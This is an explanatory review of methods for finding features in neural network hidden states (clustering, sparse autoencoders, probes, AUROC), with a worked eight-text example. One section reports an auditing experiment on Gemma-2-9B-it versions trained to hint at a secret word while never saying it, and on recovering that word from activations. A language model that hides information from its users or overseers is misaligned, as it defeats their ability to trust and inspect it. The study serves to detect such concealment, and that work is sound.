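# Finding candidate features inside neural networks: clustering, sparse features, probes and error mining

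## Hidden states, detectors and labelled datasets

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state or an activation, which the next layer uses. Engineers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody decides what each number in a hidden state should represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One of their basic tasks is to establish which differences between inputs show up in the hidden states, for example whether the states for legal text differ from those for other text, or whether a negation in a sentence changes them in a regular way.

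Nobody has thought to look for some of these differences. Researchers can propose candidates using four methods, each based on a different kind of evidence. Clustering groups hidden states that lie close together. Sparse autoencoders find directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild the states. Probing looks for differences between the states of examples that people have already labelled, and error mining looks for states that occur when the model makes mistakes. Each method produces a rule that takes a hidden state and returns yes or no.

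The search for features inside neural networks is older than today's language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to 1991, when Elman looked for the main directions of variation in a small network's hidden states and followed those states word by word through a sentence. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected single units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters.

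### Recording a hidden state

A transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out with a list of d numbers, where d runs to thousands in current models, and every layer adds something to that list:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at the token's own position. So although the word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, its hidden states in the two sentences can differ a good deal a few layers later.

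To record a hidden state, a researcher runs the model on a text, copies the list of numbers at a chosen layer, and saves it with the text and the token's position. A text of n tokens gives n lists of d numbers. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, collected states from one layer in batches of 128 passages with 128 tokens each, or 16,384 hidden states per batch. The choice of layer matters because a property visible at one layer may not be visible at another. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used layers 10 and 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B.

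Each hidden state belongs to one token, while a label usually belongs to a whole text ("this text contains a negation"). Researchers therefore have to combine the token scores into one score for the text, which they call pooling. Wu and colleagues score every token and keep the maximum. Suppose a rule for negation gives the six words of "The tenant did not pay rent" the scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The maximum is 1.1, which comes from the word "not". The average is only 0.3 because the other five words score low. Taking the maximum suits a property that appears in one place in the text, but a long text has more tokens and so more chances of one high score by accident.

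Another option is to read only the last token's hidden state, which can contain information from all the tokens before it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an evaluation in which classifiers used only the final token's state for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

### Features, concepts and detectors

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a property stated in human language, such as "contains a negation". Researchers use both words inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of "feature" for single neurons, for directions in the space of hidden states and for the nodes of a circuit. Peng and colleagues use it for a single number in a layer's output. The inconsistency comes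 partly from an old ambiguity, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) addresses with two terms from philosophy. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a pattern of numbers that occurs with negation, and the content is what it represents, in this case negation.

Barez and colleagues define features more strictly. To count as a feature, an internal structure must predict a concept and also be causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes what the model does. They also let "concept" cover units of information that have no natural human description. The causal requirement is sensible, but recording hidden states isn't enough to test it, because the test requires intervening in the running model.

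A detector, or discriminator, is a rule that turns a hidden state h into a score s(h) and answers yes when the score reaches a threshold t. The score can come from any function. Often it is a weighted sum,

s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

and the list of weights w then marks out a direction in the space of hidden states. A state scores high if it lies far along that direction. Other detectors measure how close a state lies to some reference point.

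A candidate is a proposed detector that nobody has validated yet. Even if it later passes its tests, it may capture only part of how the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

A labelled dataset is a set of inputs marked yes or no for a candidate, with a record of who or what gave each mark. The record matters because it shows what the marks are based on. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts after being told to include a given concept. These texts were marked "yes" because of that instruction, and a reader might disagree with the label.

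### Eight texts

In an invented example, a model produces one hidden state of two numbers for each of eight short texts. A reader has labelled every text for two concepts, legal text and negation.

| Text | Legal text? | Negation? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | no | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| n2 | no | no | 0 | 0.1 |
| a1 | yes | no | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| a2 | yes | no | 1.8 | 0 |
| b1 | no | yes | 0 | 1.0 |
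| b2 | no | yes | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| c1 | yes | yes | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| c2 | yes | yes | 1.9 | 0.9 |

If we use the second number as the score for negation and set t = 0.5, the detector outputs yes for b1, b2, c1 and c2 and no for the rest, which matches all of the reader's answers. With t = 1.0 it would miss c2. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, so it helps to have a way to evaluate the score without a threshold.

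The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives that the detector catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* interprets the area, for medical diagnosis, as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC equals the number of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, plus half the number of tied pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

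For negation, the example has four positives (b1, b2, c1, c2) and four negatives (n1, n2, a1, a2), which make 16 positive-negative pairs. The second number is at least 0.9 for every positive and at most 0.1 for every negative, so it is higher for the positive in all 16 pairs and its AUROC is 1.0.

The first number does much worse. Text b1, with 0, ties with n2 and ranks below the other three negatives, for 0.5 points. Text b2, with 0.1, ties with n1 and ranks above n2, for 1.5. Text c1, with 2.0, ties with a1 and ranks above the other three negatives, for 3.5. Text c2, with 1.9, ranks below only a1, for 3. The total is 8.5 out of 16, or 0.53, which is close to guessing. For legal text, the first number would have scored 1.0.

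AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and takes no account of how rare the property is. Suppose each of the four negatives appeared a hundred times. The first number would still have an AUROC of 0.53, but a detector that flags texts whenever the first number exceeds 1 would go from two false alarms among four flagged texts to 200 among 202. When the property is rare, most of the texts a detector flags can be false alarms even if its AUROC is high.

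The example is simpler than real networks in one respect, since each property has its own number. In practice, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A property can still be recovered from such mixed numbers, as rotating the axes of the example by 45 degrees shows. The rotation preserves the distances between the eight points, but the new coordinates are proportional to the sum and the difference of the old numbers. Neither coordinate alone ranks more than 12 of the 16 negation pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75, even if its sign can be flipped. A weighted sum of the two recovers the old second number and ranks every pair correctly.

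This is the reason for looking at directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions stand for concepts in real models. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with many known exceptions.

### Concepts with and without a name

A researcher who wants to know whether the model represents negation can start from the reader's marks and look for a detector that matches them. A researcher with no particular concept in mind has only the eight pairs of numbers to start from. They may notice that four of the states have a large second number, read the four texts, and only then come up with the label "negation". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field's methods, describes these two approaches as finding network components for given roles and finding the roles of given components.

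Peng and colleagues draw the line by asking whether the concept is an input to the task or an output of it. "Does this text mention dogs?" has the concept as an input. "What concepts predict engagement with news headlines?" has it as an output. They add that an unknown concept in this sense may be perfectly familiar once somebody finds it: everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not have known that surprise predicts clicks. (They go on to argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding unknown concepts.)

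A harder case is a property that people have no word for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and people do not yet understand whatever general pattern lay behind it. People can still learn a concept that has no name, however. The paper also reports that researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters.

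Naming a feature after a familiar concept can also mislead. OpenAI found a unit in a language model that correlated with the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new word for such a unit, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Similarly, in the eight texts, a high second number in b1, b2, c1 and c2 fits "negation", but it would fit "contains the word *not*" equally well if all four texts contained that word. We would need more texts to distinguish the two.

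Unnamed features can also be named later. The 500 concepts that Rumbelow took from AxBench, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", began as automatic descriptions of units in a sparse autoencoder. Once a unit has a description, anyone can collect texts labelled for that concept and train a probe on them.

### The shared steps

Whatever evidence a method starts from, the work runs through much the same steps.

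1. Collect hidden states. This means choosing a model, a layer, the inputs, and whether to keep every token or only the last.
2. Propose a detector. In the example this could be "the second number, with t = 0.5".
3. Label inputs with it. The detector runs over a collection of inputs and marks each one yes or no, and the dataset records that the marks came from the detector.
4. Describe it. Someone reads inputs with high and low scores and says what separates them. Peng and colleagues outline a common automatic version, in which a language model receives both groups of texts and names the concept that the high-scoring ones share.
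5. Check it on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in building or choosing the detector.

The order of the steps varies a little, since probing starts with a description and a set of labels before there is a detector, and error mining starts by finding which answers the model got wrong. The labels for the last step must not come from the detector, because checking it against its own output would always show agreement. They can come from a person or from a language model that reads the texts without seeing the detector's scores.

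Held-out data matter most when there are many candidates to choose from. The full set of regions or units that an unsupervised method produces is called a dictionary, and one of Rumbelow's dictionaries has 5,796 regions. Suppose that 5,796 detectors ranked four positive and four negative texts independently and at random. There are 70 ways to place four positives in a ranking of eight, and only one puts all four on top, so about 83 of the detectors would score a perfect 1.0. With 72 positives and 72 negatives, the best detector would still score roughly 0.68, but it would score only about 0.5 on fresh texts.

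Rumbelow guards against this by choosing the best region for each concept on 144 texts and reporting its AUROC on 72 others. The procedure uses labels only to choose a region, because the dictionary was built without them. Probes need labels from the start. The table shows the four methods in their basic form.

| Method | What it needs as input | What its detector looks like | Where its labels come from |
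|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Hidden states, and a setting for how fine the groups should be | Closeness to a region's centre or to an example state | Membership of the region; a person or a language model names it afterwards |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large number of hidden states, a dictionary size and a degree of sparsity | The activation value of one latent (one unit of the autoencoder) | The latent's activation; a person or a language model describes it afterwards |
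| Probing | Hidden states and yes-or-no labels for a concept | Usually a weighted sum of the state's numbers | People, an existing dataset, or a language model that writes texts to order |
| Error mining | Hidden states, the model's outputs and the correct answers | A group or direction in which mistakes are unusually common | Comparison of outputs with correct answers; a person or a language model names the shared property afterwards |

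## Evidence from closeness: clustering hidden states

In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, recorded its hidden states, and grouped the ones that lay close together. The states for nouns formed one large group and the states for verbs another. The verbs split further by whether they require, allow or never take a direct object, and the nouns split into animate and inanimate things. Elman had given the network none of these categories, but words with similar continuations ended up with similar hidden states.

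Clustering methods look for features in groups of hidden states that are close together. Later layers compute their results from the hidden states, so two states with nearly the same numbers will usually lead to nearly the same results. A dense group of states is therefore a reasonable candidate for a feature. The methods differ in how they measure closeness, how they choose the number of groups, and what they store about each group.

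### K-means and hierarchical clustering

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick K starting centres, for example K of the hidden states.
2. Assign every state to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state changes cluster.

A round never increases the total squared distance between the states and their centres, so the procedure always stops. It doesn't always stop at the best grouping, as the eight texts show.

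When k-means with K = 2 starts from texts n1 and a1, the four non-legal texts are closer to n1 and the four legal texts are closer to a1. The centres move to (0.05, 0.575) and (1.925, 0.525), no text changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with a perfect detector for "legal". When it starts from n1 and b2, it stops just as quickly, but with the four negated texts in one cluster and the other four in the second. The total squared distance is 2.1 for the legal grouping and 7.1 for the negation grouping. Researchers usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest total, so they would discard the negation clusters.

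With K = 4, the best grouping is the four pairs. Negation is still not a single cluster, because b1 and b2 form one cluster and c1 and c2 form another. If we score all eight texts by their closeness to the centre of one of these two clusters, the AUROC for negation is only 0.75, whichever we choose. Legal and non-legal texts differ by about 1.9 on the first number, while texts with and without a negation differ by only about 1.0 on the second, and closeness depends mostly on the larger difference. If we multiplied the second number by three, the negation difference would be the larger one, and two clusters would recover negation.

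A common way to choose K is to plot the total squared distance for each value and look for a bend, or "elbow". For the eight texts, the totals for one to five clusters are 9.1, 2.1, 1.0, 0.09 and 0.06, so using more than four clusters reduces the distance very little. The bend is less clear in real hidden states. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied k-means to models trained on program code, found no clear elbow at any layer, and chose 350 clusters by trial.

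Hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing K in advance. It starts with every state in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The record of merges is a tree, which the researcher can cut at any height. In the example, the four pairs form first. Then the two legal pairs merge (their centres are 0.95 apart), then the two non-legal pairs (1.05), and finally the two resulting clusters merge. The tree has a branch for "legal" and one for each of the four combinations, but none for "negation".

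Standard hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of states, or n(n − 1)/2 distances for n states. That is 28 distances for eight texts and about 20 billion for 200,000 tokens, which take up 160 GB at eight bytes each. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hierarchical method took about 3.5 hours on 100,000 tokens, used 229 GB on 200,000, and failed on larger sets. K-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes using 17.5 GB. Since 200,000 tokens is only about twelve of the batches Rumbelow collected, plain hierarchical clustering is not an option for data on that scale.

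### Recursive k-means and the decoy test

Splitting from the top down with k-means is one way to build a tree of clusters with little compute. An experiment from September 2026 used nearly 25 million hidden states from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The clusters were fitted on a random million of these states. K-means first divided them into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two. Five rounds of splitting gave 2,048 clusters.

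Many clusters were easy to name. The first 64 included clusters for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. For example, the forms "is", "was", "are" and "be" ended up on both sides of the first split in the verb cluster.

To measure this, the author used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. In each of 500 trials per dictionary, the judge received two sets of 20 text snippets with the relevant token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge correctly picked the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, and nearly as often even with only 64 clusters. For the latents of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units, the figure was about 79%.

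The test selected examples much more strictly for clusters than for latents. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, and the test used the 20 closest to the centre, roughly the top 0.01%. Each latent had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets were about half of them and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, the same pool would leave about 5,000 candidates per cluster. The 18-point gap could count in favour of clustering only if both sets of examples came from the same percentile.

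The 97% itself is also questionable, because a dictionary that grouped tokens only by spelling would presumably do very well on this test. A cluster containing only the word "in" would be easy to tell from the decoy, because the marked word is the same in all 20 snippets and different in the decoy. The Qwen clusters did go somewhat beyond spelling, with separate ones for "in" after a verb, "in" in medical writing and "in" at the start of a sentence. A harder test would take the decoys from other clusters of the same word.

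### Vector quantization

Vector quantization replaces each hidden state with the nearest entry in a list of vectors, called a codebook. K-means centres can serve as a codebook, but Yu and colleagues learn one jointly with two small networks. They hope to combine the low computational demands of k-means with the more coherent groups of hierarchical clustering.

The first network, the encoder, transforms a hidden state h into a vector z. The algorithm finds the codebook vector e closest to z, and the second network, the decoder, produces a reconstruction ĥ of the original state from e alone. Training reduces

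‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²,

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second keeps the encoder's output near the codebook. The codebook vectors themselves follow a moving average of the outputs that land on them. If a vector goes unused for too long, the algorithm moves it to a state that the codebook currently represents badly. After training, all tokens with the same codebook vector count as one concept.

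The method processes the data in small batches, so its memory use grows only from 1.9 GB at 10,000 tokens to 2.5 GB at 500,000. It took about nine minutes on the larger set. The comparison is somewhat rough because Yu and colleagues measured graphics memory for two of the methods and ordinary memory for the hierarchical one. K-means also has a small-batch version, which would probably have closed much of the gap.

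The evidence on quality is more mixed. Yu and colleagues asked three language models to rank the concepts from each method by how well they fitted the studied model's output, on 50 examples for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Vector quantization had the best average rank in eight combinations, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. Users of vector quantization also have to tune the codebook size, the weight of the second term and the rule for unused vectors.

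*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that takes its codebook vectors from one layer and learns to rebuild the states of a higher layer, so that the groups reflect what the model computes between the two layers. People who saw visualizations of the resulting concepts correctly identified the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clustering.

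### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning needs no training. It passes over the hidden states once and uses a simple rule known as leader clustering.

1. From a sample of states, compute a centre μ and a distance threshold θ.
2. Centre and normalise each incoming state: φ(h) = (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖.
3. Compare φ(h) with the stored exemplars, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors). If the nearest exemplar is within θ, the state joins its region.
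4. Otherwise the state becomes the exemplar of a new region.
5. Stop when a full batch of 16,384 states adds no new region.

Centring removes a large offset that hidden states share, which would otherwise make the angle between any two states small. The user sets the threshold θ by choosing a percentile p. With p = 2, about 2% of the pairs in the sample are closer together than θ. The threshold and the data then determine the number of regions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the method produced 203 regions with p = 10 and 20,295 with p = 1.

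Exemplars stay fixed once placed. When Rumbelow tried using running averages as centres instead, some regions drifted towards the overall mean and took in most of the data. A fixed exemplar also has the advantage of being a real hidden state whose source text is known. The method still stores the average of each region's members for later use, and this average is often a better detector than the exemplar.

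For the eight texts, the centre is μ = (0.86, 0.70). A threshold of 30 degrees produces the four pairs, and a threshold of 90 degrees produces two regions, "legal" and "not legal". At 50 degrees, the regions depend on the order of the texts. If a1 comes before the other legal texts, they all join its region because they are within 50 degrees of it. If a2 comes first and c1 next, c1 starts a second legal region because it is 56 degrees from a2.

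Rumbelow measured how much this matters in practice by building dictionaries from the same data in five different orders, at three resolutions. She paired up the regions of different builds and compared their averages. A region's stability turned out to be partly predictable from a single build. If a region C has |C| members, its coherence is

c = ‖Σ φ(h)‖ / |C|,

which equals 1 when all members point the same way and falls as they spread out. The statistic D = log₁₀(|C| c²) had a rank correlation of about 0.68 with stability. In the fifth of regions with the highest D, the average cosine between matched regions was 0.80 to 0.83, and in the lowest fifth it was 0.59 to 0.62.

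A researcher can then drop the least stable regions before interpreting any. But the number of members alone gave a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65, so D is mostly a measure of size. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, which is far closer than chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Still, another build could easily give texts near the edge of a region a different label, which is a good reason to treat their membership as uncertain.

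### Searching for concealed words

Rumbelow also tried the method on a task with a known answer. The task uses 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. For each version, she built a dictionary from 500 conversations, using only the hidden states at two fixed formatting tokens before each reply. She then ran the original model on the same conversations and listed the regions that contained states from the trained version but none from the original. To interpret a region, she ranked the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary by how similar their vectors were to the region's average.

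In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one new region had the secret word among its top four entries, and in 12 of those the word ranked first. For "book" and "song", the top entries were related words, such as "novels" and "musicians", so 19 versions had either the secret word or related words among the top entries. For "rock" and "salt", she found nothing at this layer or six others.

Rumbelow produced the list of new regions without using the secret, but she chose the best region by looking for the word she already knew, and she judged the related words by inspection. An investigator who didn't know the secret would have to decide which region to trust. When she restricted the search to the two regions where the trained version's states were most over-represented, the secret appeared in the top four entries for 13 of the 21. She also gave words from the top region to a model that had to guess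 the secret. This helped for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but hurt for "flag" and for "chair", where the words from the selected region were "Sure" and "OK".

Thirteen out of 21 is still a good result for a method that had no labels and no hint of what to look for. However, the result depends heavily on using a comparison with the original model to narrow the list to regions that the training created. Most searches for unknown features have no such reference model.

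### Two properties in one state

The eight texts had no cluster for negation because each text belongs to exactly one cluster, which has to reflect all of the text's properties at once. Rumbelow shows the same problem in a real model with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each a number followed by two of three colours. Exemplar Partitioning gave three regions at a coarse resolution, one for each final colour, and six at a finer resolution, one for each ordered pair, but it never gave a region for the prompts with blue in brackets.

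The distances to the regions retain some of the lost information. With three regions, the nearest always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the colour in brackets. A detector could therefore use the distances to all regions, not just the nearest, although Rumbelow cautions that being near two regions is not the same as being a sum of two features.

A mixture of factor analyzers, an older statistical model that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models, also describes where a state lies inside its region. It treats a hidden state in region k as

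h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centre. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which the region's states mostly vary, and they span its local subspace. The short vector z contains the state's coordinates along these directions, and ε is noise. If z is standard normal and the noise has covariance Ψ, the states in region k have covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, so a region can be stretched in some directions and thin in others.

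Assignment is a matter of degree. The responsibility of region k for a state h is the probability that h came from that region:

Rₖ(h) = πₖ N(h | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(h | μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where πₖ is the region's share of all states and N is the normal density. If two regions have equal shares, and the density at h is 0.03 for the first and 0.01 for the second, their responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

This model would suit the eight texts well with two regions, "legal" and "not legal", and one direction in each. Both directions would run along the second number, so a text's position within its region would indicate negation. But the model would represent negation separately in each region, with nothing connecting the two directions. When a region has several directions, only the subspace they span is meaningful, because other directions spanning the same subspace fit the data equally well.

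Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures on 100 million hidden states, starting from k-means centres and using up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each. Some regions were narrow, such as one around the token "National" in which the directions tracked the token's context. Others were broad, such as one for films in which the directions separated genres. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, while in Llama-3.1-8B most regions stayed broad even at 32,000. Whether a cluster is narrow or broad therefore depends partly on the network, not just on the method.

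Another approach is to cluster the differences between states. If negation changes a hidden state in roughly the same way in legal and non-legal texts, the differences will be close together even though the states are far apart. In the example, b1 − n1 is (−0.1, 1.0) and c1 − a1 is (0, 1.0), so these differences are close together even though b1 and c1 are not.

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, pair up states at random, subtract one from the other, and run k-means on the differences. Each cluster centre is a direction c, and the score of a state h is the weighted sum h·c. The centre of the two negation differences above is (−0.05, 1.0), and scoring with this direction ranks all 16 pairs of the eight texts correctly. In real data, some differences are close to zero for most inputs and very large for a few, and these tend to produce many near-copies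 of the same cluster. The method therefore gives less weight to directions along which the states' distribution is skewed.

Cornet and colleagues compared versions of the method by measuring how well the best single concept predicted each known label. On named entities in news text, weighted k-means had a cross-entropy loss (lower is better) of 0.118 on the states themselves and 0.067 on the differences. The gap was smaller for the artists of paintings, with losses of 0.0133 on the states and 0.0119 on the differences. Without the weighting, the losses on differences were 0.084 for entities and 0.0128 for artists, so the weighting contributed a good part of the gain. The test favours large dictionaries because it takes the best of 6,144 concepts for each label, but all the versions compared here were the same size.

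Clustering the differences between hidden states treats a feature as a direction of change rather than a region of the space. It assumes that the same change has the same meaning wherever it starts. Under that assumption, negation can form a cluster of differences even though it doesn't form a cluster of hidden states. If the meaning of a change varies by region, a mixture model with separate directions for each region is a safer description.

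### From a region to a detector and a dataset

Each method gives a score and a natural rule for answering yes.

| Method | Score for a hidden state h | Usual rule for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Minus the distance from h to the cluster's centre | No other centre is nearer |
| Hierarchical clustering | Minus the distance to the average of the cluster's members | No other average is nearer |
| Vector quantization | Minus the distance from the encoded state to the codebook vector | No other codebook vector is nearer |
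| Exemplar Partitioning | Cosine similarity between φ(h) and the exemplar or the region's average | No other exemplar is nearer |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Responsibility Rₖ(h), or a position along one of the region's directions | The highest responsibility, or a threshold such as 0.5 |
| Clustering of differences | The weighted sum h·c | The score exceeds a threshold |

Sharma and colleagues use a different detector, a simple classifier that they train to predict which k-means cluster a hidden state belongs to and then apply to new code. Its training labels are the cluster numbers, so its accuracy measures only how well it reproduces the clustering.

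To turn a region into a labelled dataset, a researcher takes members as positives and non-members as negatives. Random non-members make the task too easy, since almost any description of the region will exclude them. More useful negatives are the states just outside the region, which have it as their second-closest. The choice of negatives also affects what the region appears to be about. For the cluster of b1 and b2, the nearest non-members are n2 and n1, and contrasting the cluster with them suggests "negation". Contrasting it with c1 and c2 suggests "not legal". Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who saw only one contrast would describe the cluster too broadly.

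The 20 positives closest to the cluster's centre usually look more alike than the rest of the cluster, as in the decoy test. A sample from the whole cluster, including its edge, gives a fairer picture of what the detector will flag.

### Settings, words and rare features

The number of clusters is a poor guide to how many features a model has. In an extreme case, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) keeps only the sign of each number in a hidden state and groups vocabulary tokens by the signs they share. It reports 682,323 "concepts" for one layer of Qwen 3.5-4B, while Sharma and colleagues settled on 350 clusters for their model. The models differ, but most of the gap must come from the measure of closeness and the fineness of the groups. Exemplar Partitioning uses percentiles to make thresholds comparable between layers, but someone still has to choose the percentile.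 It also ignores the length of the centred state, and Rumbelow has not yet tested whether another distance would give different regions. Running several settings and trusting the groups that recur is a sensible precaution.

Many clusters reflect the token itself rather than its meaning. In the last layer of CodeBERT, a model of program code, Sharma and colleagues matched about a third of the clusters to a shared prefix and nearly as many to a shared suffix, as in the variable names "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1". Very common tokens like "int" and the semicolon formed huge clusters with little information, so the researchers removed every token that occurred more than 15,000 times. Other clusters reflected function, such as one with "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow". Rumbelow suggests looking at what distinguishes a region from its neighbours instead of what its members have in common. If ten neighbouring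 regions all contain the word "in", the shared word does not explain why they are separate.

Weak and rare features are the hardest to find. When a weak property always accompanies a stronger one, as grammatical role accompanies the word itself, it gets its own regions only after the method has split the states by the stronger properties. K-means can overlook rare features because it minimises the total squared distance between states and their nearest centres. Twenty states at a distance of 1 from the nearest centre add only 20 to this total. If splitting a cluster of 100,000 states lowers each squared distance by 0.01 on average, the total falls by 1,000, so k-means will place its next centre there.

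Exemplar Partitioning does better here because a single distant state can start a region, but that state has to appear before the build stops. Something that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about an 85% chance of not appearing in a batch of 16,384. Dropping unstable regions can also remove rare ones. A region with five members, like the one that revealed "cloud" in the search for concealed words, can't have a D above 0.7, while one with a thousand loosely grouped members (c = 0.5) reaches 2.4.

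## Evidence from sparse reconstruction: dictionaries of features

Clustering puts each hidden state into one group, so a legal text with a negation ends up in a group for that combination. A sparse autoencoder instead describes the state as a sum of directions, such as one for "legal" and one for "negation". The same direction can appear in many sums, so two directions are enough for all four combinations in the eight texts.

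The approach is older than language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field built an algorithm that describes natural images as sparse sums of patterns. The patterns it learned resembled those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, *Structuring Sparsity*, 2026).

### A few directions out of very many

The method assumes that a hidden state is approximately

h ≈ b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m.

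Each vⱼ is a unit vector that represents one feature, zⱼ is zero or a positive number that gives the feature's strength in this state, and b is an offset that all states share. There are many more directions than the state has numbers, but almost all the strengths are zero for any given state. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store features in this way.

A network can store more features than its hidden state has numbers because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. The hidden states of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Suppose we measure a feature of strength 1 by how far the state lies along its direction. Twenty other active features of the same strength would add an error of about 0.09, which is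 small. With 2,000, the error would be about 0.9, making the measurement nearly useless. Storing features this way therefore works only if few are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions or the strengths in advance, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn both. Its first half, the encoder, computes the value of each latent from the hidden state:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·h + cⱼ).

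This is a weighted sum of the state's numbers plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions to produce a reconstruction:

ĥ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m.

Training adjusts the weights eⱼ, the directions vⱼ and the constants to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

on average over a large number of states. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by halving every value and doubling every direction.

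The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. If a state lies 2.0 along a single direction and the latent for that direction has value z, the loss is (2.0 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2.0 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 1.8 instead of 2.0.

Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty, keeps the K largest latent values for each state and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of K values per state across a batch, so a complicated state can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs each state several times, each time using only the latents up to a different point in the dictionary, which pushes general features toward the beginning.

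For a sense of scale, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, or 32 for every number in the hidden state. Training each one took 500 million tokens and about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each had between 80 and 320 active latents per token.

### Two latents for the eight texts

Two latents are enough for the eight texts. The first has v₁ = (1, 0) and z₁ = max(0, h₁ − 0.1), and the second has v₂ = (0, 1) and z₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.1). The offset is b = (0.1, 0.1). Text c1 has the state (2.0, 1.1), so its latent values are 1.9 and 1.0, and the reconstruction is exact.

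The first latent is active only for the four legal texts, and the second only for the four texts with a negation. The total squared error over all eight texts is 0.04, compared with 0.06 for k-means with five clusters. The error is lower partly because a latent's value can vary from text to text, whereas a cluster centre is the same for all its members. The more important difference from k-means is that "negation" now has its own latent.

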